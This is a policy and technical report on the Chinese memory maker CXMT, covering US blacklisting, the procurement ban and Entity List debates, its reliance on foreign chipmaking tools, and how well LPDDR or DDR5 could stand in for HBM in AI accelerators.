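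According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*, CXMT also argues that its chips follow a civilian standard set by the industry body JEDEC. This is probably its weakest argument, because standard memory can also go into military equipment and the Pentagon's published reason concerns the company's affiliations, not its products.

Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says the case will test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough to make a company "military-linked", according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). He thinks recent rulings on Hesai (a maker of laser sensors), the drone maker DJI and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec show that judges are willing to examine the government's evidence.

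The DJI case is the most useful guide to CXMT's lawsuit. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington sent part of the DJI case back to the lower court in September. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the lower court had upheld the finding without reading the classified version. But the appeals court rejected DJI's other three main arguments, including its due-process claim. Its rulings bind the court hearing CXMT's case, so CXMT's due-process claim looks difficult. CXMT's complaint that the Pentagon reversed itself without new evidence may do better, since the DJI ruling held the Pentagon to the reasons it had given.

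News reports up to late November mention no ruling in CXMT's case. A victory would lift the Pentagon's restrictions but not the procurement ban, which is in a separate law that names CXMT. The Commerce Department could also still add the company to the Entity List.

### The ban on government purchases

Section 5949 of the defence law for fiscal year 2023 covers every federal agency, not only the Pentagon. It applies to chips from CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and to chips from their affiliates. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) sets out how the ban would work. The council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, describes two prohibitions that both take effect on 23 December 2027:

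- Agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include the covered chips.
- For critical systems, agencies may not buy electronic products that use other products containing the chips. One of the council's examples is a ground control station that flies a drone with a covered chip inside.

The ban has no minimum purchase size, so it would apply even to a single cheap laptop. Agencies may keep equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.

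Suppliers would do most of the work. Before making an offer, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips in its products come from and certify the result. If it later found a covered chip, it would have to tell the government within 72 hours. The statute allows up to 60 days, but the council chose the shorter limit for security reasons.

Crowell & Moring's *Don't Let the Chips Fall Where They May*, another law firm's briefing, gives 23 December 2025 as the legal deadline for the final rule. The council missed that deadline and published only a proposal, on 17 February 2026, which still seems to be the rule's status.

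Private companies may still buy CXMT memory and sell products containing it to the public, although Wccftech's *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory* described the ban as cutting the three companies' chips off from commercial products. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* notes that the law does not generally ban contractors from using such chips themselves. But a computer maker that used CXMT memory would have to keep it out of the machines it sells to federal agencies, and some manufacturers may decide that separate product lines are not worth the trouble.

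### What the Entity List would change

The Entity List restricts sales to a company, not purchases from it. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations, including re-exports from other countries, needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS usually reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason not to.

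How much a listing covers depends on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the Commerce Department can apply a version of the rule to a company by adding a marker called Footnote 4 to the company's entry.

The difference was clear in December 2022, when the Biden administration listed YMTC together with 21 Chinese AI-chip organisations. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, YMTC's suppliers needed a licence to ship it US goods. The AI-chip group faced a tougher penalty that effectively cut it off from technology made anywhere with US equipment.

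If the Commerce Department listed CXMT in the same way as YMTC, CXMT's American suppliers would need licences to provide it with machines, spare parts, software and technical help. Country-wide rules already restrict some chipmaking tools, but the listing would also cover ordinary items that CXMT can still buy freely. If the department also applied the foreign direct product rule, the restrictions could extend to equipment from Japan or the Netherlands. Without that rule, CXMT might be able to replace some American machines with foreign ones.

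YMTC's record suggests that a basic listing does not stop a Chinese memory maker from growing. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC had revenue of 47.0 billion yuan ($7.0 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, more than three years after it was listed, and that it is still adding fabs. High prices explain part of that revenue, and YMTC might have grown faster without the listing. A listing might also hurt CXMT more if it relies more on American machines than YMTC does.

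An Entity List entry would not ban Apple or anyone else from buying CXMT's chips, but it could make such a deal harder. Apple would need a licence to share controlled technology with CXMT, for example while adapting a chip to a new phone. It could also lose CXMT as a supplier if CXMT could no longer maintain its production lines.

### Approved but not listed

A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the entries. The report, carried by Republic World as *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, relies on two people familiar with the matter. Its sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in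 charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of worsening relations with Beijing. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there had been no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

That gap ended in November 2026, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and six affiliates to its blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). The same thing seems to have happened to CXMT. Other agencies can approve an entry, but only the Commerce Department can publish it.

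The new entries in the Megaspeed decision cover companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), so the decision does not show that the Commerce Department is ready to list Chinese companies again. No news report up to 25 November records an entry for CXMT.

### The argument over listing CXMT

The memory shortage made CXMT's status a political issue. In June 2026, as memory prices quadrupled, Apple was seeking US government approval to buy CXMT's chips (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, citing the Financial Times). Dell and HP were also evaluating CXMT memory (Akhter, 2026, *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*). Apple wanted assurances that future sanctions would not cut off its supply, and it offered to use the chips only in products sold in China.

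House members objected in a bipartisan letter on 14 July, demanding that the Commerce Department put CXMT on the Entity List. Shilov (2026), apparently describing the same letter in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, reports that they also wanted a ban on imports of Chinese memory and for US allies to follow. An import ban would need separate action, since the Entity List does not cover imports.

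On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent a similar letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority", according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). Ko, a reporter for the South Korean news site Newspim, writes that Cotton asked specifically for CXMT to be added to the Entity List and that the department had made no decision.

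The main argument for listing CXMT is that it is a state-backed company trying to compete globally in a market where the companies that can spend the most on factories have an advantage. Akhter argues that a contract with Apple would help CXMT even if every chip stayed in China, because it would show other customers that CXMT's memory is good enough. He is a lawyer for Microsoft, which benefits from cheap memory, and says his argument is based on national security, not commercial interests.

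Supporters also worry about HBM. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that US officials fear purchases from CXMT would help pay for its HBM work, according to Ko. But with its 2026 profits, CXMT can probably fund that work without Apple. Restricting the equipment it can buy would affect CXMT more than losing a customer.

Luck offers a more general reason, that the long gap in listings probably let American technology reach adversaries. That argument is stronger for obscure companies than for CXMT, because CXMT's suppliers already know what it does. One of the Reuters sources made the same distinction, noting that US suppliers may not know what a little-known Chinese buyer does.

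Opponents of a listing can argue that if restrictions reduced CXMT's output during the shortage, buyers around the world would compete for less memory. But Apple's request does not show how much CXMT could ease the shortage. *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* (Yang, 2026) notes that CXMT's fabs were already at capacity, so Apple might not get the memory it wanted even with political approval.

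The risk of Chinese retaliation is a stronger objection. China responded to the June update of the Section 1260H list by barring its public bodies from buying products made by 46 US companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. That response was limited, but the list mostly affects government purchasing. Adding CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to the Entity List could provoke harsher retaliation. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that on 24 November China extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce new chip rules introduced that month. A researcher at China's commerce ministry said it still had "many options".

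A listing also risks speeding up China's efforts to make its own equipment. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told the Global Times that outside pressure would strengthen demand for domestic chips and push China towards breakthroughs in core technologies. Chinese commentators have an interest in saying that sanctions do not work, and Ma offered no figures. Still, a company that cannot buy foreign machines has an obvious reason to invest in local ones.

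A listing would have mixed effects on hidden clusters. Over several years, it could limit the growth of CXMT's output. It would affect existing capacity much less, at least until machines began to fail for lack of parts. If it kept foreign customers away, it could even leave more of CXMT's memory for buyers in China.

### No count and no right to inspect

The three measures impose obligations on American agencies and on companies that trade with those agencies or with CXMT. They do not require CXMT to disclose how many wafers it processes, how many chips it makes or who receives them, and they give foreign officials no right to enter its fabs.

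The lists produce some information as a by-product, but little of it would help an inspector. Suppliers checking their products under the procurement ban might find CXMT memory in a computer meant for a US agency, but they would learn nothing about a data centre in China. Export licence applications would be more useful because they would show which machines American companies wanted to ship to CXMT, and the number of machines gives a rough idea of a fab's capacity. But if BIS refused nearly all applications, suppliers would soon stop applying, and any Chinese machines CXMT bought instead would not appear in US licensing records.

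The Unverified List, a separate measure, is the closest thing to an inspection in US export controls. BIS puts companies on it when it cannot complete an on-site visit to check whether they can be trusted with sensitive American technology. TRT World notes that such visits in China require approval from the Chinese commerce ministry. Beijing has sometimes allowed them, and in December 2022 the United States took more than two dozen Chinese organisations off the list after successful visits. Beijing had a reason to cooperate, because the companies regained easier access to American goods.

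Those visits checked whether companies were using American goods properly, not how much they produced. Verifying CXMT's memory output would require China's consent to much more intrusive inspections. An Entity List entry could make that consent harder to get unless the United States offered to remove the entry in return.

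## Does CXMT still depend on foreign equipment?

CXMT makes its memory in China, but many of the machines in its fabs come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. It relies on foreign machines most for printing patterns and measuring the results. Chinese toolmakers already compete well in cleaning and in the easier kinds of etching and deposition. Most published figures cover all of China's fabs together, so CXMT's own mix of foreign and Chinese machines has to be partly inferred.

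### The machines behind a DRAM wafer

A fab builds a DRAM chip layer by layer, each time depositing a film on the wafer, printing a pattern over it, etching away the exposed parts and measuring what remains. Five companies dominate the market for these machines: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that favours tighter controls, found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers, including these five. Few public sources name CXMT's suppliers, but Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Applied Materials had made over $3 billion from CXMT.

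Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. ASML makes most of the DUV machines that CXMT has to use in place of EUV. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs had at least 340 DUV machines in late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. No public breakdown gives CXMT's share. The main domestic alternative is a 28 nm scanner from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. 莊's *中國晶片「去美化」重大進展！半導體設備國產化提前破50％、7奈米驗證提速*, on the Taiwanese financial site Anue, reports that the scanner has passed process validation but clearly trails ASML's machines in uptime and in overlay, which is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. Poor overlay spoils dies, so switching to this scanner would probably lower a fab's yield.

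Etching is a mixed case because a DRAM wafer needs both easy and very hard etches. The hardest is the capacitor, which on G5 is 45 times as tall as it is wide. The etcher has to drive ions to the bottom of the hole while keeping it straight, because a hole that leans can run into its neighbour. AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, had over 8,300 etching and deposition chambers in volume production by early 2026, according to *2026年6月三家国产半导体设备公司接连扩张 存储扩产与AI投资驱动景气周期* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Its machine for the deepest holes had only reached customers for validation, in which a fab runs test wafers through the new tool, often for months, and compares them with wafers from the old one.

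Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has deployed etchers on a 14 nm line and was testing them on a 7 nm line at SMIC, according to a December 2025 Reuters report reposted by SoylentNews. Both are logic processes, which do not need capacitor holes as deep as DRAM's, so the tests are weak evidence of whether CXMT could use Naura's etchers for its hardest etch.

CXMT uses deposition machines to coat the inside of each capacitor evenly from top to bottom and to lay down the thin films for quadruple patterning. Both jobs are demanding and favour atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. *科創板第二大IPO來了！中國DRAM龍頭長鑫科技擬募資295億人民幣 融資客重押這些概念股* (陳) lists Piotech, a toolmaker in Shenyang, as a volume supplier of deposition equipment to CXMT, including atomic layer machines. The list is a guide to shares that investors associate with CXMT's listing, and it does not show which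 layers the machines handle.

Metrology tools, which measure and inspect wafers, are nearly as hard to replace as lithography tools. Without precise measurements, a fab cannot find which step is causing defects, and its yield stops improving. KLA leads this market. Skyverse, a Chinese rival, was still validating its tools at 14 nm in January 2026, according to 莊's article. Mint's *Pentagon blacklist of CXMT* also lists advanced inspection, along with EUV, as an area where China lacks strong domestic alternatives.

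The table gives two estimates of the Chinese share. The first is from Bernstein, a brokerage, and appears in Huxiu's July 2026 article. The second is from industry ministry documents on new and expanded 300 mm lines at the end of 2025, as 莊 reports them.

| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese share (Bernstein) | Chinese share (ministry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment | Almost none | 18% |
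| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | 31% | 65% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Piotech, Naura, AMEC | 27% | 61% |
| Metrology | KLA | Skyverse | 10% | 25% |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | 29% | 63% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Across all steps, Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers held 21 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2017, and expects about 43 percent in 2028. The ministry documents put the share at 55 percent, or 23.6 billion of 43 billion yuan in tenders. China's semiconductor industry association reported a rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, against a target of 30 percent, according to *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews.

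Some of this gap probably comes from what each source counts. Bernstein counts sales across the whole market, while the ministry counts only tenders for new lines, where the pressure to buy Chinese is strongest. Reuters' sources said that since 2025 the authorities have told chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to prove that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Beijing has not published this rule, and one source said that officials want a much higher share. Such a rule also gives fabs a reason to buy their easier machines at home and save their foreign purchases for lithography and metrology.

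The ministry's 18 percent for lithography is hard to reconcile with the state of China's own scanners, though it may include simpler machines for coarse layers. For CXMT's critical layers, Bernstein's "almost none" seems more accurate.

If CXMT follows the rule, around half of the equipment by value in its new Shanghai and Hefei fabs should be Chinese. The Chinese share is probably lower in its three existing fabs, which are older.

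### When does DRAM count as advanced?

US rules restrict chipmaking tools in two main ways. Some machines need a licence for any buyer in China, while a much wider range of goods and services needs one only if the buyer's fab makes "advanced-node" chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the second control as the strictest because it stops American firms from knowingly exporting almost anything to such a fab. This control's effect on CXMT depends on the definition of advanced DRAM, which the Commerce Department has changed several times.

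The October 2022 controls covered processes with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, which included CXMT's best process. A year later the department changed how it calculated half-pitch. Patel and colleagues write that this took CXMT out of the controls without any change to its process, and that CXMT also began to call the process 19 nm instead of 17 or 18.5. They suggest lobbying by toolmakers such as Applied Materials as a possible reason, but offer no direct proof. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) instead attributes the escape to CXMT itself, which "reportedly recalculated its chip features" to get around the 2022 limit.

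The December 2024 rules replaced half-pitch with two measures that are harder to dispute. They classed DRAM as advanced if its memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 the department tightened these limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

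The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for CXMT. Its 16-gigabit G4 die, at 67 square millimetres, has a density of

16 ÷ 67 = 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre

This density is under the December limit and over the January one. Cell area gives a similar result. The die holds about 17.2 billion bits, so each bit has 0.0039 square micrometres of silicon, including the circuits around the cells. If the cells fill about half of the die, each takes up roughly 0.0020 square micrometres, which is too close to the December limit to call but well below the January one. G5 is about 1.5 times as dense and would count as advanced under either version.

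American firms have needed a licence since January 2025 to supply a fab where they know CXMT is making G4 memory. Yet the Congressional Research Service wrote that September that CXMT was still "able to purchase" American chipmaking equipment, because it was not on the Entity List. These could both be true, since the control depends on the particular fab and what the seller knows about it, and CXMT also has older lines that fall outside the definition. Patel and colleagues describe how easily a chipmaker can exploit this. At SMIC, an overhead track carries wafers between a restricted building and one that is free to import. They do not report such a track at CXMT.

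The December 2024 rules also added controls on machines for making through-silicon vias. These target HBM and do little to stop CXMT from making ordinary DDR5. Other additions cover equipment for multipatterning methods, such as CXMT's quadruple patterning, and could slow its production of commodity memory too. CSIS reports that US officials expected the controls to work best if allies adopted them.

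### Dutch and Japanese rules

The December rules apply to foreign companies through a broad version of the foreign direct product rule, which can cover any chipmaking machine that contains a chip made with American equipment. Practically every machine now contains one. But the United States exempted countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. It did not exempt South Korea, so South Korean toolmakers need American licences even when they ship from South Korea.

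The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended its restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023. CSIS notes that the American limit for DUV starts at the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i, so a chipmaker can still import older immersion scanners, which are DUV machines that print through a film of water to get finer lines. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, puts China's imports of immersion scanners at roughly 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them.

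In 2024 neither the Netherlands nor Japan matched the American controls on particular companies and fabs, according to Patel and colleagues. Dutch and Japanese suppliers could therefore sell machines below the country-wide limits to CXMT fabs that American suppliers had to avoid. This is probably the largest gap in the controls on CXMT, and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to close it. The bill would give allies eight months to tighten their rules, according to the Hindustan Times, and then direct Washington to impose controls on their companies itself.

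The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

### Spare parts and service

Chipmaking machines need regular replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers. A ban on these would affect CXMT's existing fabs, while a ban on new machines affects only its growth. Patel and colleagues estimated that if the United States claimed control over every tool with any American content, including its servicing, existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". They were arguing for tougher controls, and their estimate assumes that Chinese fabs could not find parts elsewhere.

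The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were using second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to make 7 nm chips. The committee takes this as a reason to restrict servicing, but a Hindustan Times article warns that if ASML had to stop servicing the machines, a Chinese lithography firm called Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

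Toolmakers have won a concession in the MATCH Act. An earlier version banned foreign companies from servicing restricted scanners in China, but the version that leaders approved in December allows it with American permission, Eastland reports.

### What CXMT bought in 2026

Guojin Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expected CXMT and YMTC to buy 55 to 63 billion yuan of equipment between them in 2026, according to *全球存储扩产+海外设备供应告急* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Huxiu's article, published within a week of it, gives 35 to 43 billion yuan for expansion at the same two companies. The figures may not cover the same purchases, but the gap suggests that outsiders know little about this spending.

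In August, Shilov described CXMT's plans as held back by limited access to advanced chipmaking tools. In The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies calls the remaining technology gap "hard to close". Export controls are only part of the explanation. Guojin found that foreign toolmakers were short of capacity and components, and that delivery times for memory equipment had stretched to between 12 and 24 months, so CXMT would have to wait for many machines even if Washington lifted every restriction.

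CXMT has responded by trying more Chinese tools. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that the company was speeding up validation of these tools in September, which suggests many were not yet ready for its production lines.

China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 12 percent in the first five months of 2026, while its fabs were expanding faster. Huxiu's article presents this as proof that domestic tools are filling the gap. Domestic tools probably explain some of the drop, but foreign deliveries were also late, and Chinese chipmakers had bought heavily in earlier years. Chinese firms' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, new controls take time to draft, which gives Chinese firms warning and a chance to stockpile. There is no public information on how many unused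 machines, if any, CXMT has in storage.

### What equipment sales reveal about capacity

Dependence on foreign equipment makes CXMT easier to monitor. A fab cannot process more wafers than its machines can handle, and foreign companies keep records of the machines they sell. Outsiders who see those records can estimate an upper limit on CXMT's capacity without entering a fab.

Lithography gives the clearest upper limit on CXMT's output. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scanner can expose 150,000 wafer layers a month and each DRAM wafer needs ten immersion exposures. Twenty scanners would then limit CXMT to 300,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needed fifteen exposures, the limit would be 200,000. An inspector therefore needs to know the process as well as the number of scanners. Multipatterning complicates the estimate further because it produces more lines from each exposure.

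An estimate for the whole country is much less useful, because SMIC, other logic chipmakers, and the large memory fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China use the same scanners. An inspector would have to know which building each machine went to and whether it was still there. According to the House committee, American officials can wait weeks or months for a visit, and Chinese security staff escort them.

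Trade statistics can also mislead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together reported about $19 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2025, while the United States shipped only about $2 billion of tools directly to China. The companies supplied much of the rest from their factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so an inspector would need the toolmakers' own sales records.

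Equipment records can help test whether China makes enough memory for a hidden cluster. But even a perfect estimate of capacity would not show where the chips go, because a fab uses the same machines and the same number of wafers whether its memory ends up in phones or in an undeclared data centre.

The ceiling also becomes less reliable as Chinese tools replace foreign ones. If China imports $10 billion of equipment in a year, its total purchases are about $12.7 billion with a 21 percent domestic share and $22.2 billion with a 55 percent share. Both percentages come from current estimates, so the same import figure could correspond to about 75 percent more equipment. Chinese toolmakers have also been cutting prices to compete with one another for orders, according to Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham, so a given sum may buy more machines from them than from foreign suppliers.

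Scanner counts should stay useful longer than spending totals, because Chinese fabs still have no good substitute for ASML's machines. The counts would become much less useful once CXMT could print its critical layers with Chinese scanners. 莊's article gives 2028 as Beijing's target for fully domestic DUV machines of the 14 nm class, but a government roadmap is weak evidence that toolmakers will meet it. Scanners already in China, and any others CXMT had bought before an agreement began, would keep working after that date.

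## Can AI accelerators work with LPDDR or DDR5 instead of HBM?

A hidden cluster that used CXMT's LPDDR or DDR5 would need accelerators designed for that type of memory, and such accelerators exist. LPDDR5X works well for processing prompts but is slow for generating answers. Training should be possible at reduced speed, but there is no public record of a large model trained on Chinese accelerators that lack HBM.

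### Why Chinese chipmakers want an alternative

Since December 2024 the United States has barred Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China. AI Frontiers explains that the rules covered separate stacks but not stacks already built into a chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that Chinese buyers could remove it. SemiAnalysis thinks this route has since closed.

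Chinese chipmakers still buy HBM through unofficial channels, at several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Within two months, Huawei had raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT, its most advanced accelerator, by 20 to 50 percent, to more than 250,000 yuan.

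CXMT's own HBM is at an early stage. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, puts the yield of its HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One source expected limited production to begin within two months. The chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous-generation HBM3 in tests. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the accelerator designer Cambricon are evaluating samples and could use the memory in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

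Estimates of how many accelerators Chinese-made HBM could equip in 2026 differ widely. AI Frontiers guessed in February that there would be enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. The article refers to 7 million "dies", but its arithmetic works only for stacks (7 million ÷ 8 per chip × 70 percent yield = 612,500). The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and the Wuhan chipmaker XMC could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The yields that Reuters reported in October make the lower estimate more believable.

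Huawei ships accelerators with memory of its own design, called HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but does not say who makes it. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that a newer Huawei design, with twice as many data lines as standard HBM4 (4,096), is on the draft programme of a chip-design conference in February 2027. Huawei has not disclosed the new design's manufacturer or yield, or said whether anyone can mass-produce it. Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will reportedly still get a considerable share of its HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

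### The bandwidth gap

CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X runs at 10,667 MT/s. By the formula in the first section, a package with a 64-bit bus delivers 10.667 × 64 ÷ 8 = 85 GB/s, and eight packages on a 512-bit bus deliver 683 GB/s. An Nvidia H100 has about 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth, or 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), about as much as 39 of these LPDDR5X packages.

| Memory | Data lines | Gigabits per second on each line | Bandwidth | Number needed to match an H100 |
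|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 module | 64 | 8.0 | 64 GB/s | 52 |
| LPDDR5X package | 64 | 10.7 | 85 GB/s | 39 |
| LPDDR6, 96-bit bus | 96 | 10.7 | 114 GB/s | 29 |
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 4 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 GB/s | 3 |

The H100 has five HBM3 stacks, which Nvidia runs below their top speed. The LPDDR6 figure comes from the Xiaomi phone that uses CXMT's chips. HotHardware's *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix* explains that it is lower than the formula suggests because 32 of every 288 bits LPDDR6 transfers carry metadata, leaving eight-ninths of the raw bandwidth for data.

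LPDDR6 therefore narrows the gap, mainly through its wider bus. DDR5 is the weakest candidate because it is slower per data line than LPDDR5X and uses far more power.

### Limits on adding packages

A processor would soon run out of edge space for 39 LPDDR5X packages, because conventional designs place the memory connections along the sides of the die. Epoch AI gives about 850 square millimetres as the maximum size of a single logic die. A square die of that size has a perimeter of about 117 mm, or 3 mm for each package before subtracting the edge needed for links to other processors.

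The 39 packages would also need 2,496 data lines. An H100 has about twice as many, but they cross only a short stretch of interposer, where wires can be very fine. Lines to LPDDR packages usually cross a circuit board, which has much coarser wiring.

Hardwareluxx's *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger* describes an example processor design by Cadence, an American supplier of chip-design software and circuit blocks. The processor has 36 memory interfaces and is intended mainly for inference (running a trained model). With LPDDR5X, it would reach about 1.5 TB/s, a little under half the bandwidth of an H100. With LPDDR6 at 14.4 gigabits per second on each line, it would reach 3.1 TB/s raw, or about 2.8 TB/s after subtracting metadata. However, CXMT's LPDDR6 has an announced peak of only 12.8 gigabits per second, and Cadence's design exists only as a calculation.

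Large capacity is the main technical advantage of LPDDR. The same design would hold 576 GB of LPDDR6, compared with 80 GB of HBM on an H100. Even the simpler 512-bit design would hold 192 GB with eight of CXMT's 24 GB packages.

LPDDR5 and DDR5 also use more power than HBM. At the efficiencies Ma and Patterson give for memory running at 6.4 gigabits per second, supplying 3.35 TB/s would take about 80 watts with HBM4, 200 watts with LPDDR5 and 790 watts with DDR5. LPDDR5's extra 120 watts per accelerator would be expensive in a large data centre but would not prevent anyone from building one. With DDR5, the memory alone would use more power than most accelerators do.

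### Why generating text suffers most

Whether low bandwidth matters depends on how much arithmetic a chip does with each byte it fetches. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the standard way to calculate this, called the roofline model. A chip's speed is the smaller of two numbers:

- its peak arithmetic speed, in operations per second
- its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs for each byte

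Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which seems to use LPDDR-like memory, can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It can therefore run at full speed only on tasks that need about 625 operations (1,000 ÷ 1.6) or more per byte moved to or from memory. On tasks that need fewer, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

Generating text takes very few operations per byte read from memory. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per byte if each weight takes up one byte. The 950PR can read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so for a single user it could perform only 3.2 trillion operations a second, about 0.3 percent of its peak.

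Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a chip can answer. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for each token. For one user at a time, eight LPDDR5X packages would allow at most about 10 tokens a second, the 950PR 23, and an H100 48.

One way to raise these ceilings is to serve many users at once, so that the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But for every new token, the chip must also re-read its stored data on that conversation, called the key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's Llama 3 70B model, this cache takes 1.3 GB per conversation at about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000. The caches for four 128,000-token conversations would need more memory than the model's weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes per weight.

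Mixture-of-experts models suit LPDDR better. They consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, so they benefit from LPDDR's large capacity but read only a fraction of their weights at a time. Patel and Singh list Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, eight LPDDR5X packages could run it at about 53 tokens a second.

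Slow memory is much less of a problem when processing a prompt. During this stage, called prefill, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt. With a 4,096-token prompt and one-byte weights, it performs about 8,000 operations per byte of weights, far more than the 625 that the 950PR needs.

The same effect appears in any large matrix multiplication. To multiply two square matrices with 4,096 numbers on each side, a chip performs about 137 billion operations but needs to move only 50 million numbers, which is about 2,700 operations for each number moved. Doubling the length of each side doubles this ratio. Real chips achieve a lower ratio because they cannot hold such large matrices in their on-chip memory and have to fetch some parts more than once.

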